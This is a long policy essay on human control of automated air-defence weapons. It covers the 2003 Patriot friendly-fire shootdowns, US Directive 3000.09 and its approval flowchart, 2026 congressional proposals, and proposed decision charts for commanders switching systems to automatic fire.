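Software that correctly identified 99.9 per cent of friendly flights over Iraq would still have produced more than four false alarms for every real missile. The last row matches the number of aircraft shot down. US batteries carried out 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two that hit friendly aircraft. Almost one engagement in five therefore killed someone on Patriot's own side, even though the system spared 99.995 per cent of friendly sorties.

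These rates are rough because many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, and the risk was higher for those that did. When an aircraft passed several batteries, each one could make a mistake. The Board estimated that the 60 or so batteries could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times. Two million sightings with one error in every 100,000 would produce 20 false alarms, more than twice the number of real missiles.

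The same software would do far better in a war with many more enemy missiles. If an enemy fired 900 missiles while friendly aircraft flew 4,100 sorties, a misidentification rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about four false alarms among 904, or less than half a per cent. A crew would then be right to trust almost any alarm. The Defense Science Board likewise says that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and the training to trust its software, were suited to heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to the war it actually fought.

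An extra check helps only if it draws on different information. Suppose that in the 1-in-1,000 case, a second source rejects nine out of ten false alarms and keeps every alarm caused by a real missile. The 41 false alarms fall to about four, and most of the remaining alarms are real. A person may catch none of the false alarms if they look at the same symbol from the same radar and have learned to believe it.

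### Hawley's diagnosis and the Army's own findings

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley sums up the team's findings under two headings. "Undisciplined automation" means designers had automated every function they could and left operators the remaining tasks, mainly watching the software and catching its mistakes. "Automation misuse" means crews had come to rely on the software without question. Hawley puts most of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and little on the soldiers who fired.

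Hawley thinks training made this worse. Crews practised fixed drills until they made no errors, and the Army took that as proof they were ready. The drills rarely included a case in which the software was wrong. Soldiers also moved to other jobs before they had time to become experts. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, because nobody in the cabin can question its output.

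The British inquiry described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained", meaning that they had met the Army's standard. But the inquiry, like Hawley, criticised the standard itself, because the crew had been taught to recognise general types of threat but not the threats specific to Iraq or the signs of a false alarm.

Hawley had a stake in the diagnosis because he had warned the Army against this use of the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But others reached similar conclusions. An Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), conceded within months that problems with training and with links between systems might have contributed to the friendly fire. The Army's board of inquiry, as Hawley quotes it, criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and thought Patriot too lethal for crews with so little training.

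The Defense Science Board gave more weight to equipment. It found that Mode IV IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not share tracks nearly as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone".

It is hard to tell from two cases how much difference better training would have made. It could plausibly have saved the F/A-18, since the tactical director only needed to remember what "ready" meant in automatic mode. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had little reason to doubt the symbol on their screen, because they had neither the codes nor the wider air picture. Hawley has become more pessimistic about training and is no longer sure what would be adequate for this kind of supervision.

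### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after Patriot shot down the F/A-18, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved the particular shot. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to request approval. No more ballistic missiles came during the war, so the new rule was not tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

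The Army also replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe. Like standby, it stops automatic fire, but an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement, so permission to fire no longer depends on an order that sounds like an instruction to prepare. The Defense Science Board had called for more operator control of this kind, a repair of Mode IV, and safe return corridors for aircraft. The senior British officer who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

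Training changed less, though the Army added cases like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question the software's classification of a track. Hawley's team ran a trial course in which expert soldiers coached crews through hard cases. The results were good, and units gained access to the extra training equipment, but the Army did not adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. By 2017 courses were still not much longer, and soldiers still left the job too soon. Hawley reports that when testers of new Patriot software departed from the script, crews still made the kind of mistakes that had brought down the Tornado and the F/A-18.

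## The US directive of 2012 and the flowchart added in 2023

Nine years after Patriot shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18, the US Department of Defense issued its first policy on weapons that select their own targets. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the policy, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, no country had previously published such a detailed policy. Most of the directive covers how the department designs, tests and approves weapons.

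### What the 2012 edition required

The Department of Defense required every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to go through realistic tests and to have controls that trained operators could readily understand. Some weapons also needed a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. Each review required approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

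The directive exempted semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempted human-supervised autonomous weapons that defended crewed bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave very little time to respond or arrive in numbers large enough to overwhelm the defence. This second exemption did not cover weapons that selected humans as targets. The last exemption was for autonomous weapons that applied only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, to equipment.

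The 2012 text also barred semi-autonomous weapons on drones and other uncrewed platforms from starting to select targets by themselves if the platform lost contact with its operator.

Paul Scharre, whose 2015 paper with Michael Horowitz set out the tasks in an engagement, told the news site Breaking Defense that the 2012 directive required a review without explaining how to get one. A programme manager could not tell from the text whom to ask or how to start.

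### What changed in 2023

The department has to reissue, update or cancel each directive every ten years. Horowitz, who by then directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, said this timetable drove the release of the new edition in January 2023. It was 24 pages long, up from 15. The additions included the flowchart, the department's ethical principles for AI, and a working group to advise programmes and support the reviewers. The new edition also changed several of the rules.

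| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised defence of crewed sites and platforms | Exempt if the weapon is on the platform or defends a fixed site | Also exempt if the weapon is elsewhere and connected by a network |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Senior review | Exempt if the targets are materiel |
| Permitted targets of exempt defences | Anything except humans | "Materiel targets" |
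| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Loss of contact with an uncrewed platform | Semi-autonomous weapons must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Request for a waiver | The three reviewing officials | Any one of four senior officials |
| Waiver of the legal review | Ruled out | Not ruled out |

The networked exemption covers only operator-supervised systems, which the directive defines by the operator's ability to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. Breaking Defense interprets the exemption as letting a weapon keep firing when the network fails and nobody can see or stop it, but the text does not clearly support this. A weapon whose only supervisor has lost contact fits the definition poorly, although the directive does not explicitly say what the weapon should do when the link fails.

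### Figure 1, question by question

The process starts when somebody proposes an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, or a modification of an existing one, for formal development or fielding. In a major programme, formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B. Laboratory work and field experiments come earlier, and Horowitz confirmed that the directive does not cover them. Fielding means making a weapon available for real operations, even if it is officially still a prototype. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

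The Department of Defense titles the chart "Flow Chart to Help Determine If Senior Review and Approval is Required". In slightly shorter wording, its decision blocks are these:

| Decision block | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does an earlier senior approval cover the system, because it is not substantially different from what officials approved, or is it intended only for semi-autonomous use? | Proceed | Go to question 2 |
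| 2. Is it an operator-supervised, anti-materiel system to defend platforms or installations with people aboard against time-critical or saturation attacks? | Proceed | Go to question 3 |
| 3. Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with an operator supervising it and only materiel as its targets? | Proceed | Go to question 4 |
| 4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets? | Proceed | Carry out the senior review, then go to question 5 |
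| 5. Did the review result in approval? | Proceed | Do not develop or field the system |

"Proceed" means that the programme may continue under the department's ordinary rules for buying weapons. It still has to pass its tests and a legal review. A weapon needs the senior review only if the answers to the first four questions are all no, so the order of those questions does not affect the result.

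Question 1 combines two unrelated reasons for skipping the review: an earlier approval and the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. An earlier approval no longer covers a weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the officials approved. The exemption depends on the modes the designers intended, so a weapon with even one mode meant to select targets by itself does not qualify, however rarely crews use that mode.

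Question 2 has the most conditions. An operator must supervise the weapon, its targets must be materiel, and people must be present at whatever it defends. The attack must also be urgent or very large. The directive's text also requires the weapon to serve "local defense" and its defence of an installation to be "static". The chart's box omits both terms, so an official who used only the chart could exempt a weapon that the text does not exempt.

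Question 3 is looser, because neither the box nor the text behind it requires the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack, or limits the weapon to local defence. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work". A drone in enemy territory may face threats everywhere, so almost any weapon on board could count as a means of defending it.

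Question 4 covers weapons such as jammers. Because of the word "only" in the question, a system that could jam a drone and also shoot it down would not qualify.

Under the directive, the department's procurement guidance must require programmes to document that a weapon falls within an exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not require programmes to publish this documentation.

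### What the reviewers check

Each review requires the approval of three officials. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the review before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the review before fielding.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
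|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | The system, training and procedures have demonstrated that they can |
| Limits on an engagement | The system keeps within the intended time, area and other conditions, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate check |
| People and objects that are not targets | The engagement logic and the plan for use together account for the risk | No separate check |
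| Failure and interference | The design addresses safety, tampering and cyberattack | The safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate check | Crews understand the system's limits, and its controls show clearly what it is doing |
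| AI, if the system uses it | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Use will be consistent with those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Some of these checks address problems that contributed to the deaths in 2003. Patriot's crews had trained for heavy missile attacks but fought among many friendly aircraft, a change in surroundings that monitoring should detect. The tactical director's order to bring the launchers to "ready" had a different effect in automatic mode, which a clear display of the system's status might have revealed.

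Figure 1 does not show that the senior review can be waived. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials named above may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to announce it. In 2012 the waiver could not extend to the legal review. The 2023 edition drops that restriction, but the change probably has little practical effect, because a separate paragraph outside the waiver still requires the armed services to have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify.

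### Three weapons on the chart

Three hypothetical weapons, none previously approved, serve as examples. The first is a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while its crew watches. The second is a guided missile that a soldier fires at a particular tank. The third is a drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds.

| Question | Ship's gun | Guided missile | Searching drone |
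|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved already, or only semi-autonomous? | No | Yes | No |
| 2. Supervised defence of people's platforms or installations? | Yes | Not reached | No |
| 3. Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles? | Not reached | Not reached | No |
| 4. Only non-lethal, non-kinetic force? | Not reached | Not reached | No |
| Result | Ordinary procurement | Ordinary procurement | Senior review |

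The missile is exempt because the soldier selected the tank. The exemption applies even if the missile's seeker looks for the tank only after launch, as long as the soldier's tactics maximize the chance that nothing else will be in the seeker's view. If those tactics fail, a seeker may find the wrong object, as Patriot's did in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 case.

If an operator had to select each tank before the drone attacked, the drone would be semi-autonomous and leave the chart at question 1. But if it kept its automatic mode as an option, it would still need the review. Letting an operator watch the drone and call off attacks would not exempt it, because supervision exempts a weapon only when it is defending something.

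But suppose the army assigns a supervised version of the drone to protect an uncrewed supply truck. If the drone attacks only vehicles, it may now leave the flowchart at question 3. Kallenborn's own example is a robot dog with an automatic cannon that carries supplies and wanders near enemy tanks. The directive does not settle how far such a machine may go to seek combat, or whether attacking first can count as defence.

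### Patriot and Aegis leave by the same exit

Patriot and Aegis each have a mode in which the software selects targets, so neither is purely semi-autonomous. Both appear to exit the flowchart at question 2. Aegis defends a crewed ship, and Patriot usually defends a base or another place where people work. Operators of either system can stop an engagement, and the automatic mode is meant for attacks too fast or too large for people to handle shot by shot. Breaking Defense, drawing on Scharre's analysis, cites both systems as examples of defences exempt under the 2012 and 2023 editions of the directive. The department does not discuss individual weapons, so its paperwork on them is not public.

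Patriot fits the exemption less clearly when it protects an army in the field. The battery that fired at the F/A-18 was near Karbala with US troops, and it is unclear whether troops near the front count as an "installation". It is similarly unclear whether the exemption applies to Aegis when it protects another ship, but the networked exemption of 2023 seems to cover that case.

An official who applies Figure 1 to Patriot and Aegis therefore records no and then yes for both. The chart has no question about how many friendly aircraft are nearby, how the software identifies them, or whether the crew has learned to doubt the software. Exempt weapons must still meet the general rules on testing, training and clear controls, but they avoid the requirement that three senior officials verify compliance twice.

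Another reason older weapons are not reviewed is that reviews take place before development and fielding. Patriot and Aegis had been in service for almost 30 years when the first edition appeared, and the directive has no clause requiring officials to review weapons already in use.

If engineers modify an older weapon that never had a senior review, the weapon needs one unless its intended use is exempt. Under today's rules, Patriot's 1988 upgrade against ballistic missiles would have given officials a reason to consult the flowchart, but they would still have reached "proceed" at question 2. A change of target matters under question 1 only for weapons that officials have already approved in a senior review.

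Aegis could lose the exemption if a commander used it differently, for example to fire automatically at enemy ships that were not attacking. This would not be defence against an urgent attack, so the commander would need specific approval first.

### Is an aircraft with a pilot "materiel"?

The 2012 edition did not allow exempt defences to select humans as targets. The 2023 edition allows them to select only "materiel targets", and refers readers to the department's dictionary for the meaning of "materiel". In ordinary military usage, the word means equipment. Breaking Defense points out that enemy tanks usually carry people, which is also true of aircraft. Kallenborn sees "a lot of vagueness there".

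A strict reading would exclude any target with a person aboard from the exemption. Patriot would then be exempt when set to fire at ballistic missiles, but not at fighters. That is hard to reconcile with Breaking Defense's account, since Patriot was originally built to shoot down aircraft. More likely, the weapon may select the aircraft as equipment, even though the shot will probably kill the pilot, but may not select an individual soldier.

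On this reading, officials give the same answer for a battery that fires automatically only at ballistic missiles and for one that also fires at aircraft, even though aircraft are much harder for the software to identify. Figure 1 would be more informative if question 2 had separate blocks for targets that can have people aboard and targets that cannot.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

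This phrase applies to every weapon under the directive, including those that don't require the senior review. Human Rights Watch objects that neither edition explains what level is appropriate or who decides. The standard is therefore hard to apply and almost impossible for an outsider to check.

The directive needs some flexibility, because requiring a person to approve every shot would rule out the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, which are the only defence against some missile attacks. Under the 2023 edition, reviewers must verify before development that people can exercise judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". This wording, which was not in the 2012 edition, supports the Congressional Research Service's interpretation that much of the judgement can come well before a target appears. However, reviewers still have no way to decide when there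 has been too little judgement.

Human Rights Watch also criticises the new edition for removing the word "control" from several places. An unnamed defence official told campaigners that the department had cut the word for technical accuracy, because it raised questions about how control differs from judgement. The example Human Rights Watch quotes from the old text was about losing control of a weapon "to unauthorized parties", such as hackers. The new edition still covers that danger, but describes it as interference by outsiders. It also keeps the word in the passage most relevant to Figure 1, which defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one in which "operator control is retained" over the selection of targets.

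Another complaint is about the definition of "unintended engagement", the event that the directive is supposed to prevent. The definition used to cover force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, and now covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worries that this change leaves out harm to civilians near a legitimate target. The official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition. The fear seems overstated, because the new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

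The complaint about secrecy is stronger. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Four years later, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often officials use the review, if at all, or how many weapons have received a waiver. If nearly every weapon is exempt, the long list of checks has little practical effect.

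Critics and defenders largely agree about what the directive does. Horowitz called the new edition "not a major policy change" in another Breaking Defense report, and said it does not prohibit any particular weapon. Scharre defends it on practical grounds, saying it puts in place "the mechanics to actually execute these review processes". Klare (2023), writing for the Arms Control Association, likewise thought it seemed designed to make fielding easier by clarifying the review.

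Human Rights Watch objects to a clearer route to approval because it wants bans on weapons that attack people and on weapons that work without meaningful human control. Within its limits, Scharre's point is sound, because reviewers cannot catch a dangerous design if nobody knows how to start the review. The disagreement has little bearing on Patriot and Aegis, because Human Rights Watch accepts that an exemption for urgent defence against materiel targets "may be legitimate".

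### The directive and Congress in 2026

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. In it, he also told the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden years, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger a rapid update could pose to American and allied troops. Gallego asked how the department would reduce the risk if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. The Patriot cases lend this concern some support, since all three airmen who died were on the same side as the batteries.

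In late July, Tan still described the update as pending. No public announcement of a new edition seems to have followed, so the January 2023 edition, which includes Figure 1, is probably still in force.

Meanwhile, senators tried to put the review into law. Only Congress could then change the requirement, which the department can currently change by rewriting its own directive. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. The sections on autonomous weapons largely follow the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days earlier.

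The committee's text would make the existing senior review a legal requirement, as the Arms Control Association explains, and would specify in more detail what human judgement involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate data and keep records of how it selected its targets. However, the text encourages the armed forces to use more autonomy and would not ban autonomous weapons in general. Its one absolute prohibition concerns decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons.

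The draft would also set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be more useful for Patriot than another approval. The near misses that Hawley heard of in 1991 did little to reduce the Army's confidence in the automatic mode. But somebody has to test the systems and study the records, and the committee gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

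The text also requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Senator Mark Kelly championed this wording, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The wording makes clear who must answer for a shot, but it does not ensure that this person has good information. Captain Rogers had full responsibility for firing at Flight 655 but believed the airliner was descending.

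The House Armed Services Committee's bill includes a section titled "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems", which requires the Pentagon to revise the directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves it more freedom over the details.

In August Just Security, an online journal on law and security, said the final bill was increasingly likely to include substantive measures on military AI. In mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the full House with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards. A new text of the whole bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for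 Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December, when neither chamber had yet passed it. At that point the Senate committee's provisions had no legal force, and the senior review still depended on a directive that the Pentagon could rewrite.

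## Questions for the commander who switches a system to automatic

A weapon that passes the approval chart in Directive 3000.09 may enter service, but its commander still has to decide when to let it fire by itself. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, found in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that US policy gave little guidance on this decision. He thought the directive was too vague about how a person's decision to use such a weapon relates to what the weapon does next. Almost five years later, Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), a monograph from the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, still called the employment of such weapons a gap in US policy.

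### Work's seven principles

Work proposed seven principles for the Department of Defense to adopt. In shortened form, they are:

1. A responsible human chain of command must direct and oversee any use of the weapon, and must set its objectives, rules of engagement and limits.
2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill. This includes the decision to activate a weapon that selects its own targets.
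3. People cannot transfer responsibility for the use of force to a machine.
4. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon needs enough information about its expected performance, the target, the surroundings and any non-combatants nearby.
5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may complete it alone, within authorised limits that include area and time.
6. An engagement meets the standard of appropriate human judgement if it follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Supervision of the later steps is optional and depends on the circumstances.
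7. Commanders must act on evidence that the weapon is not behaving as expected, and someone must investigate any unintended engagement of non-combatants.

Work argues that supervision should be optional, and gives the example of an air-dropped weapon that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition picks a vehicle and attacks it within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators. This is a good argument against requiring supervision for every weapon, but it is weaker for air defence, where one crew can follow the whole battle from its consoles.

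Principle 6 is also hard to apply to air defence. A commander who sets a battery to automatic on Monday is deciding about whatever appears before Friday, whereas a soldier who fires a missile at a column of tanks has decided to attack something known to be there. Principle 5 requires limits for such cases, but Work does not say how strict they must be. If they can be very loose, almost any decision to switch on a weapon would meet the standard.

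### CNA's thirteen dimensions

CNA, the US Navy's federally funded research centre, published a much longer list in the same year. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) collected 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, some of them by campaigners against autonomous weapons. They cut these to 565 questions by removing duplicates and anything nobody could test or act on, then sorted the questions into 13 groups, or "dimensions", each with a lead question.

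| Dimension | Lead question, shortened |
|---|---|
| Standard terms and concepts | Do developers, commanders and operators mean the same thing by the same words? |
| Continuity of legal accountability | At every moment, is someone who understands each component accountable for its use? |
| Degree of autonomy | Can the crew adjust it as the acceptable risk changes? |
| Necessity of autonomy | Does it bring a military advantage that justifies the added risk? |
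| Command and control | Has the commander done everything practicable to keep control, regain it after a failure and make the system fail safely? |
| Protected persons and objects | Will any be present? |
| Pre-operational audit logs | Did developers keep control of the data, software and hardware throughout? |
| Operational audit logs | Does the system record inputs, actions and results for later study? |
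| Human-machine teaming | Does the design make use of people's better judgement? |
| Test and evaluation | Did the tests reflect the complexity of the place of use? |
| Training and education | Does everyone involved understand the system well enough to avoid illegal or unethical use? |
| Duration and geographic extent | Will the mission last so long, or cover so much ground, that the planning assumptions stop holding? |
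| Civil and natural rights | Have developers done all they can to keep unfair bias out of decision aids? |

One detailed question is whether the operator can set a confidence level below which the system must ask for approval. Another is whether human control is only "mindlessly" pressing a fire button when the system suggests it. A third is whether the crew can reduce the system's autonomy when the system carries more ammunition, since it could then do more damage before anyone stops it.

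A "no" does not automatically rule out using the system. Stumborg and colleagues use the example of asking whether a system can report its own malfunctions to the operator. The answer is yes if the commander is sure that nothing can interrupt the link to the operator. Otherwise, the commander must reduce the risk or accept it. Developers face the same choice earlier, and any risk they leave in place passes to the commander.

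The list is better for finding risks than for making a decision. Nobody could work through 565 questions before a missile attack, and Stumborg and colleagues left them unranked because their importance depends on the operation. They suggest that a commander's military lawyer pick out the relevant ones during planning, with help from technical staff.

### A battery compared with a platoon

Cherry and Johnson, two lieutenant colonels who taught law at the US Naval War College, see less need for new rules. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they argue that the existing law of armed conflict and responsible government policy already give commanders enough control.

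An autonomous system can be compared to a platoon of Marines. The commander tells the platoon what to achieve and leaves it some freedom over how, but the Marines must still obey the law, the rules of engagement and their unit's standing orders. Similarly, the user of an autonomous system knows what task it should perform, but not necessarily how. Programmed limits, such as a permitted area or a condition that returns control to a person, constrain the system much as orders constrain the platoon.

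The comparison with a Marine platoon is useful because much of the commander's control lies in the orders given beforehand. But Marines can notice when their orders do not fit the situation and stop to ask. The Patriot software that classified a descending Tornado as a missile in 2003 could not take into account that coalition aircraft were landing nearby. A commander therefore has to foresee more when relying on programmed limits than when relying on a platoon.

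### A chart for commanders

No armed force seems to have published a yes-or-no chart for deciding whether to switch a system to automatic, though several works come close. Two of them deal with engagement logic. In *Cutting the Cord*, a US Air War College paper, Trsek (2014) proposes "legal decision trees" that a weapon's software would follow. Senior officers or political leaders would set the thresholds, and the weapon would hold fire if a target did not meet them. In *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, Sanders (2009) designs software that checks rules of engagement during a missile attack. The four "decision points" in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) help engineers match AI methods to tasks. An infographic called *The human element in decisions about the use of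 force* lists in order the decisions that come before an attack, but leaves out self-defence, the main purpose of Patriot and Aegis.

The chart below therefore combines published principles and has no official standing. A commander would go through it once for each class of target, such as ballistic missiles or aircraft, because the answers may differ.

| Decision block | If yes | If no or unknown |
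|---|---|---|
| 1. Have officials approved the system for this use? | Go to question 2 | No fire |
| 2. Is the target of a class it may engage? | Go to question 3 | No fire |
| 3. Can it tell that target from friendly and civilian traffic here? | Go to question 4 | Approval of each shot |
| 4. Is there too little time to approve each shot? | Go to question 5 | Approval of each shot |
| 5. Are there limits on area and duration? | Go to question 6 | Approval of each shot until someone sets them |
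| 6. Can a trained operator see what it is doing and stop it? | Go to question 7 | Approval of each shot if someone competent can give it; otherwise no fire |
| 7. Has an authorised commander ordered this mode under current rules of engagement? | Automatic fire under supervision | Approval of each shot |

**Question 1** comes from the directive and from international law. The directive ties approval to particular missions, targets and surroundings. Cherry and Johnson cite Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states that have joined it to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The legality of a weapon can therefore depend on where it is used.

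**Question 2** is about permission. Work explains that earlier US autonomous weapons compared each object they detected with a library of approved targets and would not attack anything outside it.

**Question 3** is about the system's ability "here", in the place where it will operate. CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* rates the risk to bystanders as relatively low when a ship at sea defends itself against missiles, and underwater, where there is little traffic. Work gives the example of CAPTOR, a 1979 US mine that listened for submarines and released a torpedo at hostile ones. It ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. Few kinds of object came near it, so its sensors did not need to distinguish many. A commander needs an expected error rate to answer the question for a busier place, and the Atlantic Council also wants testers to calculate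 one.

**Question 4** reflects CNA's dimension of necessity. Sanders thinks a missile attack leaves people time only to override the software. ARI has proposed a minimum of five seconds for a human decision, but would exempt time-critical defences. The answer depends on the targets' speed and how many may arrive together, so a commander can decide that automatic mode is unnecessary for a single aircraft but necessary for a salvo of missiles.

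**Question 5** draws on the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small US weapon designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt for missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles by itself. According to Work, it passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially when it searched a larger area or for longer.

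**Question 6** combines CNA's dimensions of training, teaming, and command and control. It is stricter than Work's sixth principle, which makes supervision optional. The stricter rule is easy to follow for a battery or a ship, because trained people are already at the consoles, but it would be much harder to follow for a munition that flies beyond radio range.

**Question 7** is meant to ensure that someone with the authority to take responsibility for the mode does so. The Atlantic Council wants a theatre commander or a delegate to decide on lethal force before an engagement begins. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula quotes the 2023 directive, which requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement.

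### Why the order matters, and what to do with "unknown"

The order of these questions matters because they lead to different exits, unlike the exemption questions in the approval chart. The questions that can rule out firing altogether come first. Suppose the rules forbid a battery to fire at aircraft, and a slow aircraft approaches. If question 4 came first, the commander would answer that there was plenty of time and leave the chart at "approval of each shot", although no shot is allowed.

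Identification comes before urgency because a commander who has just concluded that only seconds remain will find it hard to judge calmly whether the software can recognise an airliner. The order itself comes last because the commander needs the other six answers before giving it.

The chart treats "unknown" as "no", whereas the rule for an unidentified track depends on the setting. A battery in automatic mode may fire on such a track under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight". A commander can have good reasons for either setting, since there may be no time to find out more about a track.

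An "unknown" answer in the employment chart usually means that nobody has checked something, such as whether the IFF codes are loaded. The crew often has hours to check, and treating "unknown" as "no" gives it a reason to do so. But if the missiles come before anyone has checked, the crew will have to approve shots one by one when it may not have time.

If the answer to question 3 is "no", requiring an operator to approve each shot also helps little when the operator has only the software's label to go on. The crew then needs another source of information, or tighter settings that limit automatic fire to targets the software can recognise. For example, the commander could allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles and require approval for everything else.

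### Fixed conditions and risks to weigh

Stumborg and colleagues, writing for weapons buyers, separate requirements a system must meet from those that would be nice to have. Commanders need a similar division. They have no authority to waive questions 1, 2 and 7, however useful the weapon would be. But as Trsek notes, US rules of engagement always preserve the right of self-defence, so "no fire" should not stop a crew from defending itself in an emergency.

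Questions 3 and 4 are matters of degree. No system identifies every aircraft correctly, and "too little time" depends on how many missed targets the commander can tolerate. Question 5 is partly a matter of degree, because there must be limits but the commander has to judge how wide they should be. Question 6 could also be a matter of degree, since operators vary in skill, but the chart requires at least one trained person who can stop the weapon.

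Trsek defines risk as the probability of misidentifying a target multiplied by the consequence. The same multiplication can help a commander compare the two modes. Suppose that in a missile attack on an airfield, automatic fire would save 15 more lives than having operators approve each shot. Suppose also that it would shoot down one in every 1,000 friendly flights, each carrying two people, and that the operators would never make this mistake. Each friendly flight then adds 0.002 expected deaths under automatic fire. These numbers are invented, and the last assumption is generous to the operators.

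| | Automatic for one hour, during an attack | Automatic for a week, with a 10 per cent chance of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights | 50 | 8,400 |
| Expected lives saved | 15 | 1.5 |
| Expected deaths from mistaken shots | 0.1 | 16.8 |

The weapon and its error rate are the same in both columns, but automatic fire is clearly better over the hour and much worse over the week. Whether the error rate in question 3 is acceptable can therefore depend on the time limit in question 5. If warning of an attack usually comes early enough, the commander can keep requiring human approval to fire and switch the battery to automatic when the warning arrives.

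The sum leaves out some consequences. Montgomery warns that one accidental launch near Chinese forces could look like an attack on China and increase the risk of war. The law also forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, however many lives such an attack might save.

### Two checks on one faulty track

A commander may feel safer if two checks have to agree before a battery fires, but the second check adds less protection if it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the first.

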